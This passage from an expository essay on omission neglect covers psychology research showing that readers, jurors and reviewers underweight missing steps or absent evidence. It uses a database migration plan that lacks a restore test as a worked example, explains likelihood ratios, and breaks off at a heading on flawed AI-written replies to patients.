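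The sentence "The mother gave the candle the daughter" literally means that the candle received the daughter. Suppose a reader thinks that a writer is 1,000 times more likely to mean the reverse, and that writers drop the word "to" once in 200 sentences. The odds that the writer dropped a "to" are then 1,000 × 1/200, or 5 to 1 in favour. "The mother gave the daughter to the candle" has the same literal meaning, but to make sense of it the reader must assume that the writer added a "to" by accident. If that happens once in 10,000 sentences, the odds are 1,000 × 1/10,000, or 10 to 1 against.

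Gibson and colleagues found that readers often supplied a missing "to" but were much less likely to ignore an extra one. Staub and colleagues give a similar explanation for why readers miss a repeated "the". The eyes sometimes land on a short word the reader has already taken in, so seeing "the" twice is weak evidence that it is on the page twice.

Readers should also miss more omissions in familiar phrases, where the intended wording is more predictable. Huang and Staub found this when they reanalysed the 2018 data, but in their controlled test in 2022 the difference was too small to be reliable.

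Gibson and colleagues also found that people became less willing to correct a sentence when many of the other sentences were implausible. Similarly, a rater who has seen several careless plans might become less willing to fill in missing steps, while one who trusts the author might assume that "back up the database" includes a test. But assuming a whole step is a much larger inference than supplying a "to", and the sentence experiments don't show that people make it.

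Readers who overlook a missing word do not seem to hesitate where it should be. *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected* (Staub, Wolf and Dillon, 2026) summarises earlier eye-tracking work on repeated, omitted and transposed words. In that work, readers' eye movements were disrupted when they noticed the error, but otherwise looked as if the sentence were correct. Overlooking a missing "the" hardly matters, but a missing "no" in a radiologist's report could reverse a diagnosis.

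### Deciding that something is not there

People who suspect that something is missing still have to decide whether it is absent or they have overlooked it. Mazor (2025), in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model*, argues that this requires knowledge about oneself. His example is a shopper looking for a durian, a very strong-smelling fruit. She can't smell one, so she suspects that the shop has none, but she also wonders whether her nose is working. She sniffs a mandarin, smells it, and becomes more confident that there are no durians, because she now knows that she would have smelled one, even though the mandarin itself is not evidence about the shop's stock of durians.

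The same reasoning applies to the engineer. Suppose she thinks a plan is equally likely to have or lack a restore test, and she reads the plan without seeing one. If she skimmed it and would have noticed a restore test only half the time, the probability that the plan lacks one is 1/(1 + 0.5), or 67%. If she read carefully and would have noticed it 95% of the time, the probability is 1/(1 + 0.05), or 95%. She saw no restore test in either case, but how much she can conclude from that depends on how carefully she read.

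If she does see a restore test, she needs no such reasoning. Mazor cites experiments in which people had to say whether a faint image had appeared on a screen. They answered "no" more slowly and less confidently than "yes", even when "no" was correct. The gap in confidence shrank or reversed when researchers made people miss the image by overloading their attention rather than by making it faint. One possible reason is that people can tell when their attention has lapsed, but not when an image was too faint to see. A reviewer may therefore know that she was distracted and should reread a section, but she is less likely to know that she has overlooked a restore test because the plan calls it something else.

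Mazor also points out that an absence is easier to detect when people have a precise idea of what should be there and where. If someone writes out the alphabet and skips from I to K, the missing J is obvious. If the letters are scattered over the page, people have to search to establish that there is no J, and they are less sure of the answer.

### Reading a plan without a standard

Reviewing a plan also means comparing what is on the page with something else, but the people in these experiments had something definite to use for the comparison. Those searching for a plain circle knew what it looked like and could see the whole card. Those looking for a missing bumper had seen the original car, and those reading about Amanda and the swing knew enough English to tell that a word was missing.

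A missing "the" breaks a rule of grammar, but a plan often has no such standard to check it against. Version B of the migration plan has no restore test, but its forty steps are all grammatical and numbered from 1 to 40 without a gap, so the engineer has to supply the standard herself.

Some plans do come with a standard, such as a company template or a list of requirements. If Agostinelli and colleagues were right about why their result reversed, a reader who checks each step of the plan against the template will tend to find steps that don't belong. To find a missing step, she should go through the template and look for each item in the plan.

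## Thinking of what should have been there

An engineer with no template to check a plan against needs her own list, on paper or in her head, and will look only for the items she thinks of.

### Why a reviewer has to name the gap

A reviewer who is unsure about the address in step 14 of version A can ask a colleague or check the server. With version B, she has to think of the term "restore test" before she has anything to ask about, but then she can quickly search the plan to see whether it includes one.

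*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this argument. It is about language models that write answer keys and tests for other systems, but the argument holds for any reviewer, human or machine. Let V be the set of all items that could appear in a piece of work, S* the set that belongs there, and Ŝ the set the writer included. An item in Ŝ but not in S* is a commission, and an item in S* but not in Ŝ is an omission.

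Suppose the reviewer now has an oracle that correctly answers any question of the form "does item x belong?" She can ask only about items she can name, and she has fewer questions than there are items outside Ŝ. Nobody has told her how many items belong.

The reviewer can expose any error of commission with a single question, because the item is in front of her. Omissions are different, as Chen and colleagues describe in their Observation 2. If two possible versions of S* agree on everything the writer included but differ elsewhere, the oracle will give the same answers for both unless the reviewer happens to name an item that belongs to only one of them.

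Suppose there are 100 possible steps and the plan has 40 of them. The reviewer asks about 59 of the other 60, and the oracle tells her that none of those 59 belongs in the plan. She still can't certify that nothing is missing, because the plan may need the one step she hasn't asked about.

An engineer with a real plan is worse off, since nobody can list every step a migration might need. She also lacks a perfect oracle, but a better one would not find the missing restore test for her, because she would still need to know what to ask.

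Chen and colleagues show only that a reviewer cannot prove that there are no omissions, and she can still notice one. They don't estimate how often people think of missing items, but people do. A reviewer who knows how many items there should be can even detect an omission without knowing what was left out. If the company's standard migration has 41 steps and she counts 40, she knows something is missing but still has to work out what. Counting doesn't help with most plans, because nobody knows how many items they should have.

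When a plan goes through several rounds of review and reviewers only strike out what is wrong, each round can raise the share of the remaining lines that are correct, but the share of needed items that the plan covers stays the same. After five such rounds, a plan could have no wrong commands left and still lack a restore test. Reviewers can also propose additions, but they may propose the wrong ones, as AI models often did when Chen and colleagues asked them to repair answer keys with planted gaps.

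### Forty considerations and one gap

Suppose a migration plan needs to cover 40 considerations and covers 39. A reviewer with a 70% chance of thinking of any given consideration has a 70% chance of noticing the missing one, however well she understands the other 39.

A second reviewer helps only if he thinks of things the first reviewer doesn't. If each independently misses the gap with probability 0.3, both miss it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so together they catch it 91% of the time. But if they had the same training and read the same manuals, he may miss whatever she misses. In that case, they catch the gap 70% of the time, the same as she would alone. Most real pairs probably fall somewhere in between.

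If the plan had ten gaps instead of one, she would find seven on average. Her comments would look thorough, but the chance that she had found all ten would be 0.7¹⁰, or less than 3%.

Even these figures are generous, because they are based on every consideration being equally easy to think of, and writers tend to leave out the hard ones. Suppose 30 of the 40 considerations are familiar, and a competent engineer thinks of each with probability 0.9. The other ten are obscure, and she thinks of each with probability 0.1. On average she thinks of 28 of the 40, or 70%.

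A writer with the same odds would leave out 12 considerations on average, three familiar and nine obscure. A reviewer with the same odds would catch 2.7 of the familiar ones and 0.9 of the obscure ones, or 3.6 of the 12, so her catch rate falls from 70% to 30%. A second, independent reviewer would raise it only to 39%. Reviewers can also miss errors of commission when they share the writer's false belief, but the line is still there for somebody else to question.

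Chen and colleagues have some evidence on how much repeated attempts overlap, at least for language models. They asked models to list every acceptable answer to a question. Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, found 42% of the answers in one attempt. Ten attempts, with the settings changed to encourage variety, found 49% between them. If each of the ten had been as good as the single attempt and independent of the others, they would have found more than 99%. The ten attempts apparently missed many of the same answers, much as reviewers with the same gaps would.

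Their experiments also suggest that listing is harder than judging even when every candidate is in view. They gave models 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models judged the words one at a time in one version and listed all the words that fitted in the other. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.77 for judging and 0.48 for listing, on a scale where 1 is perfect and both missing and wrong answers lower the score.

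That weakness largely disappeared when newer models had time to reason. GPT-5.1's score for listing rose from 0.67 to 0.98, about level with its score for judging. A model that reasons can apply the rule to each word in turn before it answers. When the models had to write software tests from a prose description, with no short rule to apply, reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.8 considerably but did not help GPT-5.1. Writing a migration plan is more like writing those tests, because no short rule determines which considerations belong in it. Stronger models released since then may do better.

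### People often don't sense the gap

If incomplete work made people uneasy, a reviewer could treat her unease as a sign to look harder, even if she didn't know what was missing. Psychologists have tested this by removing something important and checking whether people's judgements change as they should.

In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment from their 1978 paper *Fault Trees*. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system could fail into branches. The researchers showed college students a tree of reasons a car might not start. The full tree had six branches (the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, and mischief), plus a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six branches removed.

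The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. All of them read in the instructions that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility, which was why there was a branch for other problems.

Students with the full tree put 7.8 of every 100 failures under "all other problems". For students whose tree left out the starting system, the ignition and mischief, that figure should have risen to 46.8, because failures from those causes now belonged in that category. It only doubled, and the students assigned the remaining 30 or so failures to the branches they could see.

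In a second study, the same researchers replicated this result and also found that people with an incomplete tree thought cars were less likely overall to fail to start. If raters respond to a plan's list of risks in the same way, leaving out three serious risks will make the whole project look safer.

The researchers also tested professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, and found them almost as insensitive as the students. The mechanics certainly knew that ignition systems fail, but this knowledge apparently didn't come to mind, or they didn't use it. By contrast, Ofir (2000), in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased by an incomplete tree, although they still did not adjust fully.

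Failing to think of the missing causes is only one possible explanation. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation, which they called availability, and two others, ambiguity and credibility. The branches are ambiguous if a cause could reasonably go under more than one of them. A student might count a faulty starter as a battery problem and so have no reason to put it under "other". Credibility is the reader's trust in whoever drew the tree. A student who assumes that an expert has included all the important causes will expect few others, which is sensible if experts usually do include them.

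The mechanics were also asked only to estimate numbers. Nobody asked them what else could stop a car from starting, and if somebody had, they would surely have mentioned the ignition. The experiment shows that people may not ask themselves that question, even when they are given a branch for other problems.

Ellen Markman's 1977 experiment comes closer to reviewing a document. She asked children in their first three years of school to help her improve the instructions for a new card game. Players were to turn over their cards and see who had the special card, but the instructions didn't include what made a card special. The older children asked about the omission with little prompting. Younger ones often seemed satisfied until they repeated the instructions or tried to play.

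Trying to play the game helps because the child eventually needs the missing information. An engineer can similarly imagine that the copy has failed on the night of the move and ask what the team would do next. She would turn to the backup and might then wonder whether it works.

Children can also fail at this kind of task when no information is missing. Markman's follow-up study, *Realizing that you don't understand* (1979), tested whether children from the third to the sixth grade noticed when a text contradicted itself. They often did not, although they could recall the information, could draw the necessary inferences and were generally willing to question the experimenter. Markman concluded that they could make the comparison but didn't do so spontaneously. Both halves of a contradiction are on the page, so at least some of the difficulty at that age lies in checking a text at all.

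Adults can feel well informed after reading half the arguments. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, gave 1,261 people in the United States an article about a school whose water supply was drying up. The school could merge with another school, or stay separate and hope for rain. Every version of the article included one neutral fact. A control group of 252 also read three arguments for merging and three for staying separate, while 503 people read only the arguments for merging and 506 read only those for staying separate.

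People who had read one side rated their information as highly as the control group did, and felt just as competent to make the decision. But the side they had read strongly influenced their choice. In the control group, 55% recommended merging, compared with about 88% of people who had read only the case for it and about 23% of those who had read only the case against. People who had read one side were also more confident in their recommendation, at 71 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 65 in the control group.

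The equal ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because only one part of the researchers' five-part measure covered whether there was enough information. The other four covered whether it was relevant, believable, important and trustworthy, and half an article can be all of those. The extra confidence may have come from reading arguments that all supported the same side, since the design changed the balance of the arguments as well as their number. Participants also did not think they knew everything. When the researchers asked how curious they were to read a second article, the average answer was 70 out of 100.

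Half of the people who had read one side went on to read the other, and the researchers wrongly predicted that they would cling to their original view. About two-thirds did keep their recommendation, but as a group they split much like the control group, with 52% in favour of merging. Their confidence also fell slightly. The missing arguments influenced people once they saw them, so the participants hadn't simply been too stubborn to consider the other side.

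An earlier experiment by the same team had similar results. Both experiments used a problem that was new to participants, and The Psychologist, a British magazine, suggests that future research could test topics people already know well. That would show more about how an engineer reads a migration plan.

### Letting the description decide what matters

Consumer psychologists have studied the same difficulty in people who judge products from incomplete descriptions. They call this insensitivity to missing information "omission neglect". Shoppers who read that a camera has a sharp lens and a sturdy body, and nothing about its battery, should judge it more cautiously than those who read good things about all three, but they often don't.

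Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003), in *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, argue that this happens partly because people take their standards from the description itself. Someone with no firm idea of what makes a good bicycle may read about a particular bicycle's frame and paint and come to think that these are what matter, so the description seems fairly complete.

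To test this, researchers had 171 students read four comments about a bicycle. Some students read about its cornering, comfort, frame and styling, and the others read about its gears and brakes, warranty, weight and ride. After 90 seconds, the researchers took the comments away and asked the students to list the features that matter most in any bicycle. They then counted how many listed features came from the description the student had read and how many came from the other one. They also gave the students a short test on bicycles.

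| Knowledge of bicycles | Students | Features listed from their own description | Features listed from the other description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 91 | 2.31 | 1.00 |
| Moderate | 62 | 2.18 | 1.42 |
| High | 18 | 2.22 | 1.78 |

Students who knew little about bicycles listed more than twice as many features from the description they had read as from the other one. The difference was not statistically significant among the 18 most knowledgeable students, but that group was too small to show that experts are immune. The effect of knowledge fits an earlier study, from 1992, in which people with low or moderate knowledge of cameras gave similar ratings whether they read a few good points or many, while experts were more cautious when they had read only a few.

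The students may have assumed that nobody would mention a feature unless it mattered. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues accept that this could contribute but doubt that it explains everything, because knowledgeable students would presumably make the same assumption, but they behaved differently. That reply isn't decisive, since someone who already knows what matters in a bicycle has less reason to infer it from the description.

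A second experiment tested whether a comparison helps. All 83 students read about a car with a low price and three good features, and 37 of them also read about a second car at the same price with six other good features. On a scale from −4 to +4, students who saw only the first car rated it 1.29 on average, and those who saw both rated it 0.66. Students who saw both cars also no longer treated the first car's features as more important than the others.

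The second car could also have lowered the first car's rating by contrast, because it came with more good points. The researchers acknowledge this possibility. The comparison didn't significantly reduce students' confidence or their sense that they had enough information about the first car. It seems to have changed what they thought was important without making them feel that something was missing.

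Whether people can compare items may explain why some studies find them sensitive to missing information and others do not. According to Sanbonmatsu and colleagues, people tend to adjust for the amount of information when they judge several items with different amounts, but not when they judge only one. Seeing a second plan that includes the restore test could likewise help a rater notice that the first plan lacks it.

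The third experiment used a design based on the fault trees. Ninety-eight business students read about three good features of a car. Before rating the car, they divided 100 percentage points of importance among either those three features or a full list of nine. Both lists also included a category for "all other attributes".

Students who saw the full list of nine features gave the three described features 34.7% of the total importance and the other six 65.3%. Students with the short list should therefore have given 65.3% to "all other attributes", but they gave that category only 19.2% and the three described features 80.8%. Students with the full list then rated the car lower, at 0.31 on average compared with 1.65 for those with the short list. (The paper prints these averages in reverse order, but its text makes the direction clear.) The full-list students were also somewhat less likely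 to think they had enough information, though the difference in confidence was again too small to be reliable.

Pfeiffer, Deval and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation*, found that people were more sensitive to missing information when thinking in concrete rather than abstract terms. They found no difference in this effect between primary and secondary missing features, although earlier work had suggested there might be one.

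*The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (Mantel, Montag-Smit and colleagues, 2022) reports that a good mood helps people notice important omissions. In the first experiment, 39 students did a word-association task with either pleasant or neutral words and then read an advertisement that listed four good features of a pen. Students who had worked with pleasant words were less keen to buy the pen (3.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.0 for the others). They also gave lower ratings to four features that the advertisement had not mentioned, but not to the four that it had.

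The researchers took this as a sign that the happier students had noticed the gaps, but the students never said so. In two later experiments, people in a good mood also wanted more information about the product, which is more direct evidence. The result suggests that the tendency to overlook missing information varies with circumstances.

Prior knowledge, a second product and a full list of features all work by giving people a standard that doesn't come from the description. A rater could try to create her own by writing down what a migration needs before she opens the plan. The experiment with the car doesn't quite test this, because the students saw the list after reading the description and didn't have to think of any of the nine features themselves. If the rater thinks of 28 of the 40 considerations, her list will help her check for those 28, but she will still have no reason to look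 for the other 12.

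## Giving an absence the weight it deserves

Suppose the engineer has found the gap in version B of the migration plan and written "no restore test" in the margin. She still has to decide how much to lower the plan's score.

The missing test should affect her score in two ways. It is a risk in itself, because the backup may be useless, and the size of that risk depends on how often backups fail and what the orders are worth. It is also evidence that the planner may have been careless elsewhere, in places she can't check. Psychologists have mostly studied absences as evidence, often with mock trials, and probability theory provides an exact standard for how much weight such evidence deserves.

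### What finding something and not finding it are worth

Suppose a detective looks for a suspect's fingerprints on a door handle. They turn up in a share a of cases in which the suspect is guilty and a share b of cases in which he is innocent. If she finds them, she should multiply the odds of guilt by

a / b.

If she looks and doesn't find them, she should multiply the odds by

(1 − a) / (1 − b),

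because the prints fail to turn up in all the remaining cases. These two numbers are called likelihood ratios. A ratio of 1 means that the result tells her nothing.

Suppose the chance of finding a suspect's prints is 80% if the suspect is guilty and 10% if the suspect is innocent. Finding the prints multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.8/0.1, or 8. Not finding them multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, which is a factor of 4.5 in favour of innocence. A detective who began with even odds should be 89% sure of guilt if she finds the prints and 18% sure if she doesn't.

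The table compares this with two other invented cases.

| What someone looks for | How often it is there | If found | If not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints | 80% of guilty cases, 10% of innocent ones | 8 to 1 for guilt | 4.5 to 1 for innocence |
| A threatening letter | 10% of guilty cases, 1% of innocent ones | 10 to 1 for guilt | 1.1 to 1 for innocence |
| A restore test in a plan | 90% of careful planners, 30% of careless ones | 3 to 1 for a careful planner | 7 to 1 for a careless planner |

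A threatening letter is stronger evidence of guilt than the fingerprints, but the lack of one means almost nothing, because most guilty people don't write one. A restore test is only weak evidence that a planner is careful, since many careless planners include one too. Leaving it out is stronger evidence of carelessness, because few careful planners do so.

One rule covers all three cases. When a is larger than b, presence counts for more than absence if a + b is less than 1, and for less if the sum is more than 1. (The condition a/b > (1 − b)/(1 − a) rearranges to a − b > a² − b², and dividing both sides by a − b leaves 1 > a + b.) The sums in the table are 0.9, 0.11 and 1.2.

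The saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore wrong whenever a and b differ, although the evidence may be too weak to matter. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, examines the saying with the same kind of probability theory and points out that astronomers, archaeologists, biologists and doctors all reason from absent evidence. Weak absences can also combine into stronger evidence, since ten independent ones that each favor a hypothesis by 1.1 to 1 together favor it by about 2.6 to 1.

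### Why favouring presence is often sensible

In *A Bayesian view of covariation assessment*, McKenzie and Mikkelsen (2007) argue that people who pay more attention to what is present may be following a rule that usually works. The paper looks at how people judge whether two things go together, such as a gene and a personality trait. In decades of experiments, people had given the most weight to cases where both were present and the least to cases where both were absent. Researchers usually called this a mistake, because the standard formula for correlation treats the two kinds of case alike.

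McKenzie and Mikkelsen ask how strongly each case supports a correlation when both features are rare. Suppose 10% of people have the gene and 10% have the trait. If the two are unrelated, 1% of people have both and 81% have neither. If they are moderately correlated, at 0.5, the figures are 5.5% and 85.5%. Meeting someone with both therefore favors a correlation by 5.5 to 1, while meeting someone with neither favors it by only 1.06 to 1. If 90% of people had each feature, the two ratios would swap.

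Most features that people have a word for are rare in this sense. Most things aren't red, and most people don't have a fever. If people have learned this from experience, they should change their preference when they know that an absence is unusual.

McKenzie and Mikkelsen tested this with 160 students, who first learned from 50 profiles that a gene and a trait were either both rare or both common. The students then chose which of two people was better evidence of a link, one with both features or one with neither. When the features were rare, 16% chose the person with neither, compared with 39% when they were common. The students were right to choose that person more often when the features were common, but even then most chose the person with both.

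Familiar material had a stronger effect in a second experiment, where students looked for a link between emotional health and dropping out of school, knowing that few pupils were disturbed and few dropped out. Most chose the disturbed pupil who had dropped out as the better evidence, even when the record was worded "emotionally healthy: no, graduated: no". With unfamiliar genes and personality types, they mostly chose whichever person had two yeses.

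McKenzie and Mikkelsen acknowledge that the students may have mentally turned "did not graduate" into "dropped out" and so reasoned about something present. A reviewer does the same if she thinks of version B as a plan with an untested backup.

*When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* applies similar reasoning to events that haven't happened. Such an event may still happen or may never happen, and its absence should be more noticeable the more one expected the event. Suppose a monitoring system normally sends an alert on half of all days. It would stay silent for a week by chance only once in 128 weeks, so a silent week suggests that it has broken. If it normally sends an alert on one day in a hundred, a silent week is unsurprising.

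### Where the defence fails

The argument from rarity doesn't apply to safeguards that a competent planner would normally include. If 90% of careful planners and 30% of careless ones include a restore test, its absence deserves more weight than its presence.

Other safeguards are rare even in good plans. If only 10% of careful planners and 1% of careless ones rehearse the whole move on a copy of the shop, the lack of a rehearsal is almost no evidence that the planner is careless. A reviewer therefore needs to know how often careful people include each item, which an experienced engineer may have a fair idea of but a newcomer has to guess.

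Eerland describes an analysis by Wells and Lindsay (1980) of data from an earlier police line-up experiment. When the culprit was in the line-up, 84% of witnesses identified him and 16% did not. When an innocent suspect took his place, 60% identified the suspect and 40% did not. An identification therefore favoured guilt by only 1.4 to 1 (84/60), while a failure to identify the suspect favoured innocence by 2.5 to 1 (40/16).

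These ratios won't hold everywhere, because a line-up in which 60% of witnesses pick an innocent man is a poor one. But a later analysis of 94 experiments also supported treating failures to identify a suspect as evidence of innocence. Courts have not always treated them that way. Eerland cites a 1973 observation that line-up witnesses were called to testify only if they had picked out the suspect.

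Rassin (2013), in *Presence bias and the insensitivity to the diagnosticity of nonidentifications*, suggests a reason. His participants could think of more alternative explanations when a witness identified nobody than when the witness picked someone. They also thought that picking a foil, someone in the line-up other than the suspect, was more informative than picking nobody.

A reviewer can find excuses for a missing restore test in the same way. Perhaps the planner thought it too obvious to mention, or the company's standard procedures already require it. These explanations are sometimes true, but the likelihood ratio already accounts for them, because they are why 10% of careful planners leave the test out. If she lowers the ratio again after thinking of one of them, she counts it twice.

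### Two decks of cards

To show that people underweight absences, researchers need a task in which they know the right weight. Cherubini, Rusconi and colleagues (2013), in *Missing the dog that failed to bark in the nighttime*, built one from two decks of 100 cards. Each card had some letters on it, and a table showed how many cards in each deck had each letter. The experimenters picked a deck at random and showed participants a card from it. Participants had to decide which deck the card probably came from, or whether both were equally likely.

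In one problem, the card had a B and a C but no D and no F.

| Letter | Cards with it in deck 1 | Cards with it in deck 2 | On the card? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 90 | 2 | yes | 45 to 1 for deck 1 |
| C | 70 | 22 | yes | 3.2 to 1 for deck 1 |
| D | 95 | 10 | no | 18 to 1 for deck 2 |
| F | 96 | 10 | no | 22.5 to 1 for deck 2 |

The participants did not see the last column. The two letters on the card favour deck 1 by about 143 to 1, and the two missing letters favour deck 2 by 405 to 1. The missing letters are stronger evidence, so the probability that the card came from deck 2 is 74%.

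The present and absent letters favoured different decks in all 18 problems, and on average they were equally informative. Across three studies with 126 participants, people chose correctly about 64% of the time when the present letters were the better guide. When the absent letters were the better guide, people usually still chose the deck that the present letters favoured, and they were right only about 27% of the time, which is worse than guessing among the three answers.

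The rarity of features in everyday life can't justify these answers, because the table gave the actual numbers. Having to subtract from 100 to work out how many cards lacked a letter doesn't explain them either. Participants' choices hardly changed when one study supplied those numbers alongside the others, or when another supplied only those numbers. Participants were also more confident in answers that agreed with the present letters than in answers that agreed with the absent ones.

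Few people can multiply four ratios in their heads, however, so the participants had to simplify. Someone who looked up only the letters on the card would give this pattern of answers. A reviewer who judges a plan only by the steps it includes takes a similar shortcut.

Doctors may be better at weighing the absence of symptoms they know from their work. Cherubini and colleagues cite a 1981 study of physicians in a real clinic, which found no significant tendency to underestimate what an absent symptom reveals. The study's researchers were cautious about this result because, if patients without one symptom usually had another, a doctor might have seemed to use the absent symptom while relying on the present one. The card problems avoid this difficulty, but people solving them can't draw on the kind of experience that might have helped the doctors.

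### Jurors and a negative test

Jurors often hear that an investigator looked for something and did not find it. In *Evaluating Negative Forensic Evidence*, Thompson, Scurich and colleagues (2017) studied this kind of evidence with mock trials in which a defendant had allegedly fired a gun, but a test had found no gunshot residue on him.

Thompson and colleagues distinguish negative evidence from missing evidence. Evidence is negative if the police test for residue and find none, and missing if they never test. Similarly, a rater who has read the whole plan and found no restore test has negative evidence, but one who has seen only a summary needs to ask for the rest before marking the plan down.

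The value of a negative test depends on how often the test detects residue on someone who has fired a gun. The table shows this value, assuming that people who haven't fired one never test positive. The last column shows how sure of guilt a juror should be after hearing of a negative test, if they were 80% sure before.

| Chance of detecting residue on a shooter | Value of a negative result | Probability of guilt afterwards |
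|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 80% |
| 50% | 2 to 1 for innocence | 67% |
| 60% | 2.5 to 1 for innocence | 62% |
| 90% | 10 to 1 for innocence | 29% |
| 100% | proves that he didn't fire | 0% |

In the first experiment, 115 undergraduates were less likely to convict when the test always detected residue than when it never did, so they considered how good the test was. But a negative result from a test that worked half the time affected them no more than one from a test that never worked. According to passages quoted in Temple Law School's summary of the research, the students gave "little or no weight" to the negative result from the test that worked half the time.

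The second experiment used 420 people called for jury service. They were more likely to convict when the chance of detection was 0% or 50% than when it was 100%, but their verdicts did not differ between 50%, 60% and 90%. The small step from 50% to 60% might not change many yes-or-no verdicts, but the step from 60% to 90% should, because it makes the negative result four times as strong. Thompson and colleagues suggest that jurors use a crude three-level scale, on which a negative result means nothing, something or a great deal.

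If raters do the same, they will deduct about as much for a missing safeguard that 60% of careful planners include as for one that 90% include. They would then give too little weight to the absences that are most informative about the planner.

An expert's advice may not always change how much weight people give a negative result. In Thompson and colleagues' first experiment, it made no difference whether an expert stressed the value of the negative result or told the students that it was inconclusive. But Eerland describes a 2007 study by Jenkins and Schuller in which an expert's advice did matter. The defendant had allegedly drugged a woman, and tests found no drugs in her blood or urine. The negative results made people less likely to think him guilty, unless an expert also told them that a negative test does not rule out drugging.

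### A fistfight and a forgotten search

In *Biased evaluation of incriminating and exonerating (non)evidence*, Eerland and Rassin (2012) used a longer and more realistic case. They gave 188 law students a file of about 22 pages on a man suspected of beating another man in a fight. One group read only the file. The others also read about extra police investigations. In some of these, the police tried to incriminate the suspect, for example by searching for his fingerprints on the victim's clothes. In others, they tried to clear him, for example by checking whether a witness had a reason to lie. The police either found what they were looking for or did not.

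| Extra investigations | Average estimate of guilt | Would convict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 58% |
| Incriminating evidence found | 84% | 83% |
| Incriminating evidence not found | 67% | 42% |
| Exonerating evidence found | 63% | 32% |
| Exonerating evidence not found | 71% | 46% |

Finding incriminating evidence raised the average estimate of guilt by about 15 points, while failing to find it lowered the estimate by less than two. But the overall difference between finding and not finding evidence was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), and it came mainly from the incriminating evidence. Eerland and Rassin saw no sign of the feature-positive effect in the conviction rates.

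The students' estimates may also have been reasonable. An attacker can easily punch a man without leaving fingerprints on his clothes, so finding none may be only weak evidence that a suspect is innocent. Students in a pilot study had rated the strength of the evidence, but their impressions don't show how often real attackers leave prints.

Another possibility is that the students forgot about the unsuccessful searches. Eerland, Post and colleagues tested memory separately in *Out of sight, out of mind* (2012). Psychology students read the same file and then 32 sentences about further investigations, such as "Fingerprints of the suspect were present on the victim" or the same sentence with "absent" in place of "present". They judged the suspect's guilt, wrote down every investigation they remembered, and then listed those they had used in their decision.

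| Investigation | Remembered | Used in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Incriminating evidence present | 29% | 21% |
| Incriminating evidence absent | 29% | 13% |
| Exonerating evidence present | 39% | 20% |
| Exonerating evidence absent | 20% | 8% |

The students remembered the absence of incriminating evidence just as well as its presence, but they used the absence less often. They remembered the absence of exonerating evidence less well than its presence. Poor memory therefore explains only some of the neglect. Eye tracking showed that the students spent slightly longer on the sentences about absent evidence than on those about present evidence, so they had not skipped them.

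These results depend on which evidence the students said they had used, and people don't always know what influenced them. Their estimates of guilt couldn't show which kind of evidence had influenced them, because everyone had read a mixture of present and absent evidence.

Eerland's thesis describes two further experiments that help to separate memory from weight. In one, some students read each sentence once and others read it aloud three times. The first group remembered 38% of the present evidence and 31% of the absent evidence, while the second remembered 45% and 41%. Repetition improved memory but did not significantly narrow the gap between present and absent evidence, although 56 students could have been too few to detect a modest change.

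The other experiment relied little on memory. Students read a story about an attack on a barkeeper and gave a new estimate of the suspect's guilt after each of 32 pieces of evidence. Each piece was present for some students and absent for others. For example, the suspect either appeared on the bar's security footage or did not. On average, a present piece moved the estimate by 3.5 points and an absent one by 2.4.

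The students gave absences about two-thirds as much weight as presences, even when they had just read about the absences. Eerland accepts that this may sometimes be correct, since finding evidence can reveal more than failing to find it. The card problems are stronger evidence of a mistake, because their right answers are known.

### Warning people about absent evidence

Rassin found in 2014 that a hint about absences helps people solve puzzles in which they have to discover a missing symbol. In her 2012 thesis, Eerland had tested whether a warning makes people give more weight to absences that a case file already reports.

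In her first experiment, 66 students read a file on an assault. Among other things, it reported that the police had found none of the victim's DNA on the suspect's clothes. Before giving their verdict, half the students read that failing to find evidence can be as informative about innocence as finding it is about guilt. The others read a request to treat the case as real.

Students who had read the warning were more likely to list at least one failure to find evidence among their reasons. But their average estimate of guilt was 72%, compared with 76% for students who hadn't read it, a difference too small to be reliable, and they were no less likely to convict. A rater might similarly add a comment about the missing restore test and leave the score unchanged.

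The second experiment used a fuller warning. It told students that people tend to underweight absent evidence, and gave the example of DNA, which people find more convincing when it turns up than when it doesn't. This time the 69 students read a short summary of a murder case with little evidence against the suspect. Those who had read the warning put the probability of guilt at 38.5% on average, and the others put it at 45.6%, a statistically significant difference. One of the 37 students who had read the warning chose to convict, compared with four of the other 32, but these are too few convictions to show an effect.

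The fuller warning may have worked because it was more concrete. But the second experiment also used a different crime, a much shorter file and weaker evidence, so comparing the two experiments can't show that the wording made the difference.

It is also unclear whether the warning improved anyone's judgement. Its example suggested that people are too quick to blame suspects, so it might have made students more lenient regardless of the evidence. To rule this out, Eerland would have needed a second case where the absent evidence meant little and a good warning should not have changed the estimates. A warning for raters needs the same test, since it could lead them to mark down plans for lacking steps that few careful planners include.

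## How often human reviewers catch omissions in real documents

The cards and case files used in laboratory studies are simpler than most documents that professionals check. To learn how reviewers handle real documents, researchers plant flaws in them, give them to professionals, and count the flaws the reviewers find. Such a study is relevant to the feature-positive effect only if it includes both omissions and errors of commission, because reviewers who miss most omissions may miss most other flaws too.

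The closest tests come from medicine, where doctors already check AI-written text at work. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that more than 100 health systems use generative AI to help doctors answer patients' messages.

### Four flawed replies to patients

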